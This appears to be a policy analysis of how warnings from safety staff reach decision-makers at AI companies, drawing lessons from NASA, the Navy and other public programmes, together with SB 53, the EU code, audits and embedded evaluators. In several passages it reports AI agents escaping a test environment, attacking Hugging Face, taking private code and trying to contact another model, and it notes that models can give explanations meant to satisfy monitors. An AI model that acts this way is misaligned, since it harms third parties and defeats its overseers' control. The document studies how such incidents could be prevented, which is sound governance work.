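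California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that the Attorney General can also use older laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance. The state wants court orders against OpenAI, the profits from any misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be only $400,000. A court may count violations differently, but an order that changed how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more than the money. To get such an order before an attack, the Attorney General would have to persuade a judge that a test was unlawful even though it had not yet harmed anyone.

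SB 53 helps the engineer most if the company dismisses her. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask a court for a temporary order against the company, and the judge must consider how her treatment might frighten her colleagues. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is only 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company in the "large" category, so her own lawsuit is the main deterrent.

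SB 53's protection depends on whom a covered employee warns. The law's list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, with which Korbak was in contact before OpenAI dismissed him, so an employee who takes a warning to one may have no claim under the law. LawAI adds that the law doesn't protect the evaluators from retaliation either.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill some of these gaps. The version Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 covered contractors as well as employees and did not require a minimum number of deaths.

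### The European code and the AI Office's inbox

The European Union focuses more on who inside a company is responsible for risk. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet them. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. Their statement explaining this appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the code.

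According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code must assign four roles (risk oversight, risk ownership, monitoring and assurance), provide enough resources and protect whistleblowers. This division of roles is close to the three lines model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company must choose its own staff or outsiders to assess whether its risk management works, and must report the results to its management body or an equivalent such as the board.

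The code defines a management body as having an executive function, running the company, and a supervisory function, overseeing the people who run it. Different members of the same board can perform these functions. The distinction matters at a company like OpenAI, whose chief executive is also a director, because an assessment of his decisions is more useful if it reaches directors who did not take part in them.

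Signatories must also keep records of the key decisions in their risk assessments, so that the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, can ask to see them. If the engineer's company had signed, the office might later be able to find out who let the tests continue and why, but the manager would still not have to reply to her.

The code has stricter rules than California for reporting incidents. If a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that the model was involved. The limit is two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption. In California, the usual limit is 15 days, and the definition of an incident is narrower. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. Deception can also count if a model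 deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have hurt anyone or caused $1 billion in damage, so whether OpenAI had to report it under SB 53 probably depends on the rule about deception.

The code also notes that evidence may be scattered before an incident. Its introduction says that relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time a company realises what has happened, so companies need to record it beforehand. OpenAI's leaders needed this kind of shared record in July, before the evaluations resumed.

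The AI Office opened its own reporting channel at the end of November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it, according to Pingen (2026) in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning the person's name. Anthropic's outside platform has worked in much the same way.

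At first, people who broke a confidentiality agreement to use the channel had no legal protection against retaliation. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission as saying that protection under the EU's Whistleblower Directive would begin on 2 August 2026. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer with a contract in San Francisco probably can't rely on it. She would also have to present her concern as a breach of the AI Act, because the channel doesn't cover other dangers.

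Regulators in the EU and California also have to understand the warnings they receive. The experts who drafted the code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and criticised the Commission's slow hiring rules. LawAI similarly says that California's Attorney General and emergency office need access to specialists. If nobody at the regulator can tell whether a test environment is sealed, officials will probably ask the company, and its managers will give them the same assurance they gave the engineer.

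### Audits by law and by promise

An auditor can ask to see the records, so an audit doesn't depend on a frightened employee reporting a problem. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. The engineer's problem could begin and end between two audits, but an auditor who found it afterwards could still ask why nobody had stopped the tests.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. As written, an engineer could report a flaw through the internal controls, the auditor could check whether the company had dealt with it, and the committee could question the chief executive. A company that ignored all of them would risk only its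 reputation and its relations with the government.

The accord may still have some legal effect in California, because SB 53 prohibits companies from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company could abandon its promise of an outside audit, but falsely telling the public that it had a proper audit would be a legal risk.

### An auditor who answers to the board

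Schuett argues that frontier developers should also have permanent auditors inside the company who report directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. The auditors would look for ineffective risk management, give the board a more accurate view of the danger, and be a contact point for whistleblowers. The engineer could take her concern to an auditor who doesn't work for her manager or for the executives above him. The auditor would look at the flaw and also ask wider questions, such as who checks that an environment is sealed before each test and whether that person can delay the test.

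Schuett supports the proposal with studies that associate internal audit with stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. These associations may overstate the effect of internal audit, because well-run companies are probably more likely to pay for good auditors. The studies also cover companies whose risks are more familiar than those of a new AI model.

Schuett admits that internal audits add friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on individual auditors' ability to recognise ineffective practices. Reporting to a board doesn't fully prevent capture, since auditors in one experiment lowered their risk ratings when they had to report to the audit committee. A sound reporting line also achieves nothing if the audits never take place, as with the four planned for Phoenix. Finding capable auditors may be the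 hardest of Schuett's three problems to solve in AI, because many of the people who can judge a company's safety tests already work for a developer. Schuett concludes that internal audit might not be enough but is an "obvious first step".

Gomez and colleagues address the practical questions this raises, starting with what the auditors should examine. A model-level audit checks, for instance, whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how a model really behaves. A system-level audit looks at the controls around the model, such as access, monitoring and incident response. A governance-level audit examines who makes decisions, how staff raise concerns and who can override a safeguard. The flaw the engineer found would come up in a system-level audit, and her manager's decision to carry on would come up in a governance-level one.

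Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but Gomez and colleagues rate them the most expensive and the most disruptive to a launch. They also go out of date fastest, because people find new ways round a model's safeguards. Governance-level audits are cheaper and last longer because, according to the paper, decision-making structures seldom change. That assumption looks optimistic for AI companies in 2026. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February and changed parts of it again in April and July, and OpenAI reorganised its safety staff in July. An auditor who had examined either company at the start of the year would have had to redo much of the work by the summer.

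Timing is a problem for every kind of audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so three or more releases would fall between annual audits. They recommend different intervals for different subjects, from yearly audits to continuous checks. For example, a company might review its board's role once a year but check its test environments every month. More frequent audits take more of the safety team's time, which could delay repairs that earlier auditors had requested.

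The auditors could be employees, outsiders or a mixture. Gomez and colleagues favour having the company employ the head of audit, who would bring in outside specialists when necessary. The head would know the company and could give each specialist only the access the work requires. Employees are less of a security risk but may be less independent. Access to source code and monitoring records makes an audit more reliable but increases the chance of a leak. The paper suggests ways to reduce that chance, including tiered access, secure rooms and time limits.

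The design leaves the hardest decisions to the board, which approves the audit plan and can therefore keep an awkward subject out of it. An auditor who finds a danger still has to persuade someone else to act. Gomez and colleagues compare the options by reasoning, without measuring how any of them works at a frontier developer, so their ratings of expense and friction are informed guesses.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes outside audits graded by how much confidence they justify. The four assurance levels run from time-limited audits to continuous verification that should hold up even if a company tries to deceive the auditors. An auditor with six weeks has to rely heavily on what the company shows her, and the grades would make it harder for the company to present such an audit as a thorough investigation.

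### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its unreleased models, records or staff. They are now being seriously tried for the first time. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access like that of its own employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups for a first phase. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI blog thezvi, welcomed the agreements but argued that they did not fulfil Altman's promise.

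An ordinary OpenAI employee can read internal discussions on the messaging service Slack and ask a colleague in another team what went wrong last week. The assessors have no access to Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Depending on the evaluation, it does offer them much else, including unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible for the work. This may be enough to test a particular claim about a model, but it is less useful for finding things nobody has told them to look for, such as an e-mail in which two employees complain about monitoring.

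Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing how good OpenAI's own tests are and how much they cover. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve the models.

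None of these is mainly about whether test environments are sealed, so the engineer's warning might fall outside all the assessors' work. Mowshowitz's main complaint is similar: none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's primary job. METR proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour and asked to analyse internal incidents, but the agreed scope is narrower, as OpenAI acknowledges. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run.

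Under the publication terms Apollo has described, it will write two reports that include a list of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. If information is removed, Apollo can tell readers how this affects its conclusions.

The rule on what employees say is stricter. Apollo can't publish information based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. Suppose a researcher tells Apollo that managers let a test continue after agents had reached the internet. Apollo can establish the claim independently if it finds the records. If it doesn't find them and OpenAI refuses to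 confirm the claim, the public will learn that information is missing but may not learn what it is.

This rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or have heard the story third-hand. It also works a little like a duty to answer, since readers can learn that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim. How much they learn depends heavily on how specific Apollo can be. A report that OpenAI declined to confirm "one statement about monitoring" would worry readers without telling them much, but a fuller description might reveal who had spoken.

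Transluce can't publicly share its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a similar model could fall under this restriction. OpenAI's staff would still learn of a problem and might correct it, but outsiders could not pressure them to do so.

Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information, a news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its assessment still looks to Mowshowitz much like contract work. Under the European code, an outsider is independent only if it doesn't depend on the company financially, operationally or for its management, and can reach conclusions free of the company's control. By that standard, it matters how much of an assessor's income comes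 from the company and whether the company can end the work when the findings become awkward.

OpenAI says that its rules balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. It developed them with advice from the assessors, and notes that the industry has no standard for such work yet. According to ITPro, the company calls the agreements a first phase, with more embedded work to follow, and says they support its commitments under the White House Accord. These points are fair, since outsiders with full access would also see other companies' secrets and details of how to get past OpenAI's security, and six weeks of limited access is more than the law required OpenAI to offer.

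The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October think these terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left. He asked colleagues why there was anything to negotiate, given Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer. The researchers are in dispute with OpenAI, but they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the attack. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, also called the METR agreement extremely narrow, though he thought the four projects were a reasonable first step.

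Both sides could be right about the present terms, which are useful but fall well short of what Altman promised and are closer to the lowest of Brundage's levels than to the highest. But scope is easier to widen after a successful pilot than before one, and OpenAI has already discussed a second assessment with Transluce, which would last about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce would get deeper access and see how test results affect decisions to release a model. An outsider could then begin to check whether executives change their plans when test results are bad.

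## Which lessons carry over from public programmes to AI companies and which do not

Ten warnings from public programmes and three from AI companies compare as follows.

| Case | Who received the warning | Could the reviewer stop the work? | Who could dismiss the reviewer? | Did a refusal have to be in writing? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Managers at Thiokol and Marshall | Thiokol could, but its engineers could not | Thiokol | No | NASA launched and seven people died |
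| Columbia, 2003 | Engineering and shuttle managers | No | NASA or its contractors | No | NASA took no pictures and seven people died |
| Starliner's return, 2024 | NASA managers | Yes, the technical authorities had to agree to the risk | NASA, through its centres | Yes, after a formal dissent | The capsule came back empty and landed safely |
| Navy submarine audits, 1985–86 | Navy leaders | Yes, by withholding agreement to a certificate | The reviewer's superiors in the Navy | Waivers needed a formal request | The Navy caught the decline before losing a certified submarine |
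| Sergeant York gun, 1985 | Defense Secretary and Congress | Only until the tests were adequate | The President | No | The Secretary cancelled the gun |
| Littoral Combat Ship | Defense Secretary and Congress | Only until the tests were adequate | The President | No | The Navy got 35 ships and retired some early |
| HealthCare.gov, 2013 | CMS leaders and project managers | No | CMS or its parent department | Only for the security warning | The site failed on its first day |
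| Phoenix, 2016 | The three executives in charge | No | The Treasury Board's secretariat, which had hired Gartner | No | A year later, half of employees had pay errors |
| Robodebt, 2014 | Officials at Social Services | No | The government | No | The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts |
| Kids Company, 2015 | Two ministers | No | Ministers, in practice | Yes | Ministers paid the grant and the charity closed six days later |
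| Google's Bard, 2023 | The reviewers' director, then senior leaders | No | Google | No | Google launched it as an experiment |
| OpenAI e-mails on monitoring, 2026 | Top executives | No | OpenAI's executives | No, though they did reply | The tests went on and agents attacked Hugging Face |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's executives | No | OpenAI's executives | In part, since OpenAI had to record why it accepted a risk | OpenAI shelved the model |

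Nine of the thirteen warnings did not change the decision. In eight of those cases, the people who wanted to go ahead needed no reviewer's agreement. In the ninth, the Challenger launch, they needed Thiokol's agreement and got it after a half-hour break. The Navy's auditors and NASA's technical authorities could block the work, and their warnings did change the decisions. The other two successful warnings came from people without that power, but the decision-makers already had good reasons to stop. The Defense Secretary could save billions by cancelling the Sergeant York, and another attack would have been a catastrophe for OpenAI.

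The power to dismiss the reviewer seems to explain little about whether a warning is heeded. The Phoenix executives had no power over Gartner and ignored its report, while OpenAI's executives took the advice of researchers they could have dismissed. But somebody spoke up in all thirteen cases, so if fear of dismissal mainly keeps people quiet, these cases would not show it.

Two successes out of two is also thin evidence that stop authority works. If four of the thirteen warnings would have succeeded regardless of who had stop authority, both cases with it would be among those four by chance one time in thirteen (4/13 × 3/12). That would be suggestive if the cases were a random sample, but most are well known because something went wrong or because somebody held them up as a model. The Sergeant York and the Littoral Combat Ship also had the same arrangement but opposite results.

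### The warnings nobody investigates

Inquiries get staff, money and the power to demand documents because people have died or a great deal of money has been lost, so no commission investigates a launch that went well despite engineers' objections.

Suppose 500 programmes each receive a serious internal warning. In 400 of them the reviewer reports to the programme manager, and in the other 100 to somebody else. Suppose 2% of each group end in disaster, so the reporting line makes no difference. Each of the ten disasters leads to an inquiry, and eight of the inquiries find that the reviewer reported to the programme manager. Four-fifths of the programmes without a disaster had the same arrangement, but anyone who read only the ten inquiry reports would miss this and think the reporting line was the cause.

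The largest gap in the record is warnings that managers were right to overrule. If only 8 of 107 warnings are right, as in the earlier launch example, false warnings outnumber correct ones by about twelve to one. Most of the false ones get at most a line in the minutes of a meeting.

People who compare AI with older technologies know about this problem. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses three disasters chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and says that such cases show how organisations drift, "not how often they end in failure". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds similar cautions in them, namely that history ran only once and that the surviving record may be biased.

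AI companies could collect better evidence about internal warnings than NASA did. California already requires large developers to show their directors, every quarter, internal reports of catastrophic danger and the company's responses. If a board also recorded how each matter turned out, including cases where executives rejected a warning and no harm followed, it would know within a few years how often its reviewers were right.

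### Comparisons that claim too much

Barkett and colleagues compare AI developers with the organisations behind the Challenger disaster, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the 2018 and 2019 crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. They trace the disasters to four conditions: pressure to produce, false reassurance from past success, information that stays inside one part of the organisation, and overseers who grow too close to the people they oversee. They think all four conditions exist at AI developers.

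Barkett and colleagues' general argument is reasonable, but they claim that the burden of proof at AI companies has shifted in a way "structurally identical" to NASA's. Three of the four works they cite for this date from 2018 or earlier, so they can't describe a release meeting in 2026. The OpenAI executives' reply about monitoring is better evidence for the claim, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against it. Barkett and colleagues also write that in all three disasters people raised concerns through the proper channels and lost, but their account of Three Mile Island describes operators who worked round small faults without reporting them.

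One paper acknowledges that its evidence is consistent with AI companies drifting but doesn't prove it, and proposes a test. A company that is learning would change its safety rules when new safety information arrives, while one that is drifting would change them when competitors move. Anthropic's rewrite of its safety rules in February 2026 shows that this test will be hard to apply. The company dropped its promise to pause, which looks like drift, but it also added ways for staff and trustees to challenge a decision, which does not.

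*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 forum post, goes further than Barkett and colleagues with weaker support. It calls the parallels with Challenger "structural, not merely rhetorical", partly because in both cases the organisation's own records contained evidence of the risk. But nearly every organisation that keeps careful records has evidence of risk in them. The Navy's auditors had plenty of such evidence in 1985, but the Navy lost no certified submarine.

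Accounts of the older cases can differ even on the facts, depending on the lesson being drawn. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer, attributes the loss of the submarine Scorpion in 1968 to the Navy's failure to certify it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) counts it as the only submarine covered by SUBSAFE that the Navy has lost, and blames a rushed overhaul. The Navy's account to Congress gives little support to either lesson.

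Hatz argues that AI need not closely resemble nuclear weapons for the comparison to be useful, because it can still supply concepts, help people avoid policies that failed and make ambitious proposals thinkable. This is a fair defence of the research, but a company deciding whom its head of safety should report to needs the two to be alike in the ways that matter for that decision.

### A legislature or a board

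The Pentagon's weapons tester can report to Congress, whose members the Defense Secretary can't dismiss. A safety reviewer at an AI company can at best report to the board. But legislators have interests too, so the two arrangements are more alike than they seem. Congress kept buying the Littoral Combat Ship partly to preserve shipyard jobs, much as an investor might favour a launch to raise the share price. Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, may be more impartial than a senator whose state has a shipyard.

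Most members of Congress do not have the shipyard that builds a given ship in their state or district, whereas all of a company's investors gain if its products sell. Congress can also take testimony under oath and send in its own auditors. Company directors get most of their information from the executives they oversee, and removing a popular chief executive is hard, as OpenAI's board found in 2023.

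A regulator could fill the gap if it had enough staff and power. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. A government could then weaken the check by understaffing the centre, much as Hegseth weakened the Pentagon's testing office without changing its legal powers.

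Regulators can also come to depend on the companies they regulate. According to Barkett and colleagues, Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis of the 737 MAX on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers overruled their engineers' concerns about certification. The risk of dependence is greater in AI because people learn to assess the most advanced models mainly by building them.

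### A launch date and a training run

A shuttle launch has a scheduled time, which gives reviewers a deadline for raising objections, but AI training has no equivalent deadline. A model may become dangerous partway through a training run. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI never meant to release, so a review tied to its release would never have taken place. Small daily risks are also easy to accept. If the chance of an escape is 1 in 5,000 each day, no single day's risk seems worth objecting to, but over a year the chance is about 7%.

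The Navy is a better model for continuing oversight than launch approval is, because a submarine must keep its certificate throughout its service and Naval Reactors oversees plants that run for decades. Columbia's engineers, too, were asking for a decision mid-flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a proposal from the year before the accident to give an independent safety office one of three "keys" to each launch, so that no shuttle could fly without its consent. The Board thought the idea imperfect but wanted an independent office that could halt launch preparations and also intervene after launch.

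An AI developer could similarly require a reviewer's approval before starting a large run, restarting one after an alert, or giving a model access to new tools or the internet. This would have mattered in early July 2026, when OpenAI repaired a faulty service and resumed its evaluations although some of its staff already knew about the agents' message board.

### Limits that engineers agree on

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) point out that nuclear engineers work to risk thresholds that society has accepted, while nobody has yet agreed on such thresholds for AI. AI risks are also harder to measure. An engineer can inspect an O-ring to see how much of it has burned away, but AI developers have no comparable way to measure how readily a model would deceive them.

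Unlike an O-ring, an AI model can also respond to its inspector, and some models give explanations meant to satisfy whoever is monitoring them. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI systems are less novel and less resistant to assessment than their developers suppose. They are right that much of AI safety depends on ordinary organisation, but the ability to respond to monitoring is a large difference between AI models and hardware.

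But NASA's limits were less settled than they look in hindsight. Robert Ebeling, who called the first meeting of Thiokol's engineers on the day before Challenger's launch, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the forecast was "way below what we qualified for". Marshall's project managers believed that the joint had ample margin as long as it passed a leak test at 200 pounds per square inch. *Reflections on safety* reports that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at 1 in 100. Those estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, so the two groups had no agreed measure of danger. In all, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5. Even without an agreed measure, NASA could have kept to its usual rule that the burden of proof lies with those who want to launch.

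Many important questions at an AI company are also easier to answer than whether a model is dangerous. A reviewer can establish whether monitoring covers a test, whether the test environment is cut off from the internet and whether somebody has dealt with last week's alert. The two OpenAI employees complained about this kind of gap. The Navy's rule that a missing record means no certificate would work well for these controls, even while researchers still disagree about what a model might do if the controls fail.

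### Trade secrets

Sworn testimony and a published report revealed what Reinartz decided not to tell Aldrich on the night before Challenger's launch, but the public does not know which OpenAI employees let the evaluation continue on 27 June 2026, or why. Fortune (2026) complains that AI companies test their own models and decide which failures matter and what the public should know about them. The companies have some good reasons for secrecy, since a full account of how an agent escaped could help someone else repeat the attack.

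Aviation shows that private competitors can operate even when their accident reports are public, though it took deaths to make those reports public. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says the US Commerce Department first released all its accident reports in 1931, after a crash killed the football coach Knute Rockne. The department both promoted and regulated the airlines, and after another crash killed a senator in 1935, pressure grew for an independent board to investigate accidents. The government eventually created one. The Navy keeps its reactor designs secret but has the civilian nuclear regulator review new ones. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to avoid outside review, though it does require choosing the reviewer carefully.

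*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI models in use, recommends aviation's practice of separating incident reports from legal liability, though it warns that no older industry is a complete template. Staff would have less to fear from reporting a mistake. But if the separation also protected the company, California might lose evidence for a lawsuit like the one it has brought against OpenAI. The protection should therefore cover the person who reports and leave the company liable.

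### Competitors and revenue

Commercial pressure was part of the older cases too. Thiokol feared displeasing a major customer. Boeing modified the old 737 because Airbus had announced a rival and a new aircraft would have taken longer. Kroll and colleagues add the case of Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk staff ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates could hurt the bank badly. They responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. Public bodies also had schedules to protect. NASA, for example, needed frequent launches to justify what it had spent on the shuttle.

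None of the public programmes could argue, as Anthropic does, that a competitor would create the same danger if they stopped. If NASA had waited for warmer weather, nobody else would have launched Challenger. With the losses used earlier, stopping makes sense when the chance of disaster is above 5%. If a competitor would cause half of such disasters anyway, stopping prevents only half of them, so the threshold rises to 10%.

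This reasoning applies only to dangers that a competitor would also create. Most known employee warnings about particular faults concerned the company's own tests and products. Sealing a leaking test environment removes the danger from that environment whatever competitors do, so an executive who responds to such a warning by pointing to the race has not addressed it.

The need for revenue may still weaken a company's good intentions faster than budget pressure weakens a government programme's. Warwick reports that the Columbia Board had "no confidence" that the shuttle could fly safely for more than a few years on "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone. OpenAI has been vigilant since July 2026, but each month of caution puts sales at risk, which was not true of the shuttle programme.

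### Shares, job offers and a public voice

Researchers at AI companies can often find another job quickly and attract attention when they speak, whereas Boisjoly worked for one of the few companies that made boosters like the space shuttle's. Some researchers have talked publicly about human extinction and kept their jobs. In 2023, OpenAI's staff helped to reverse their board's decision by threatening to leave, a power that no group of NASA engineers is known to have had.

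That episode also shows the limits of staff power. Threatening to leave helps staff get what most of them want, but a lone engineer with an unwelcome test result may find that most of her colleagues oppose her. People who resign in protest take their knowledge with them, and their replacements may be less worried about the danger, which makes another warning less likely.

Shares give AI company employees a motive to stay silent that civil servants lack. Suppose a researcher holds shares worth $2 million and will receive another $1 million if she stays for two more years. If her warning delays a model and the share price falls by 3%, she loses $60,000. If the company dismisses her, she loses the $1 million. She therefore has much more to lose from dismissal than from a fall in the share price. A company could reduce that larger risk cheaply: if it dismisses someone who has raised a safety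 concern, it could let their shares keep vesting until somebody outside management has reviewed the dismissal.

### Who bears the loss

In public programmes, too, the people who made the decisions rarely suffered the worst consequences. The astronauts died, and Robodebt's victims received the demands for money. NASA now requires the consent of the people exposed to a risk, but an AI company can't seek consent from everyone whose computers its agents might attack, and Hugging Face had not given it.

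The manager in the earlier example, who bore half the loss from a disaster, would stop only if the chance of one exceeded 10%. For a company that bore a tenth of the loss, the threshold would be 50%, unless the law raised its share. This is a reason to look at liability as well as reporting lines. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw on liability rules from nuclear energy, among other fields, to propose safety documentation and accountability for AI developers. The nuclear rules are a mixed model because, as Hatz explains, they often make the operator liable and require insurance but also cap what it pays, so other people bear the rest of a very large loss.

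### Where AI companies have the advantage

Young companies have fewer managers between an engineer and the chief executive. In the earlier calculation, a warning got past four managers intact 41% of the time. It would get past two intact 64% of the time. OpenAI's two employees e-mailed top executives directly, which Rocha did not feel able to do at NASA. The executives then overruled them, so OpenAI may not have had a problem getting warnings to the top.

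AI companies can also stop work quickly. OpenAI says it can now halt research work within 35 seconds of an order, whereas nobody could switch off the shuttle's boosters after ignition. But somebody has to notice the danger and give the order. By the time OpenAI suspected its agents, they had downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.

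The third advantage is a fuller record of what happened. Columbia's engineers never got the pictures they requested, whereas OpenAI had the agents' messages and much of their written reasoning. But OpenAI lacked people who were reading this material and could connect it. Frenkel and colleagues report that in late September outside engineers and researchers were still revealing new behaviour from the attack, including attempts to message Anthropic's Claude. The advantage may shrink if models learn to hide their reasoning.

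Barkett and colleagues also concede that AI developers know far more about the dangers of their work than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. That should make warnings easier to understand, but it helps less when a manager understands the warning and wants to protect a launch.

### Which designs would work at an AI company

| Design | Classification | Reason, or the change it needs |
|---|---|---|
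| Direct access to the final decision-maker | Transferable | The gain will be small where chains of command are already short |
| A shared log of anomalies, with someone assigned to read it before work restarts | Transferable | AI companies already record most of what it needs |
| A budget and fixed term for the head of safety, set by people who do not run the programme | Transferable | A board can adopt both by resolution |
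| Duty to answer | Transferable with a change | A copy must go to someone outside management, because no parliament will read it |
| Stop authority | Transferable with a change | It must cover training and internal use as well as launches, with a quick review of each halt |
| Technical authority over waivers | Transferable with a change | It should begin with controls that people can check, such as isolation and monitoring |
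| Certification by evidence | Transferable with a change | The certificate must lapse when the model or its environment changes, and outsiders must repeat some tests |
| Reports to a second master outside the executive | Transferable with a change | The law must name a regulator with specialists and a right to see records |
| Incident reports without blame | Transferable with a change | The protection should cover the employee and not the company |
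| Consent of the people exposed to the risk | Not transferable | Nobody can ask every stranger whom an escaped agent might harm |
| A direction that moves responsibility from the official to a minister | Not transferable | A chief executive has no mandate from voters to accept risks on their behalf |
| One person in charge of both development and safety, as at Naval Reactors | Not transferable | AI companies lack the director's eight-year term, second employer and proven standards |

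Safety budgets deserve more attention than they usually get. In 1990, GAO found that safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. GAO recommended central funding, but in 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had still not introduced it. An AI company could avoid the same mistake by having its board approve the safety team's staff and computing power separately. If research managers control the computing power, they can prevent a reviewer from running the test that would support her objection.

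The change to stop authority is harder to get right. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes letting technical staff as well as leaders trigger an emergency pause. But if thousands of people at a company could each stop a large run, the company would soon have more false alarms than it could handle. Kroll and colleagues suggest part of the answer. They write that permission to raise a concern matters less than whether the organisation has "agreed beforehand to treat this concern as decisive".

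For example, a company could decide in advance that any unexplained connection to the internet stops the run, whoever reports it and however close the launch is. The person on duty would then only have to show that the connection exists. A reviewer with no part in the run would decide within hours whether it can restart. For a vaguer worry, such as a researcher's sense that a model is behaving oddly, the company could require a written answer within a few days, with a copy to the board's safety committee. The stop rule would have given OpenAI's on-call staff a clear instruction on 27 June, although they would still have had to recognise what they were looking at.
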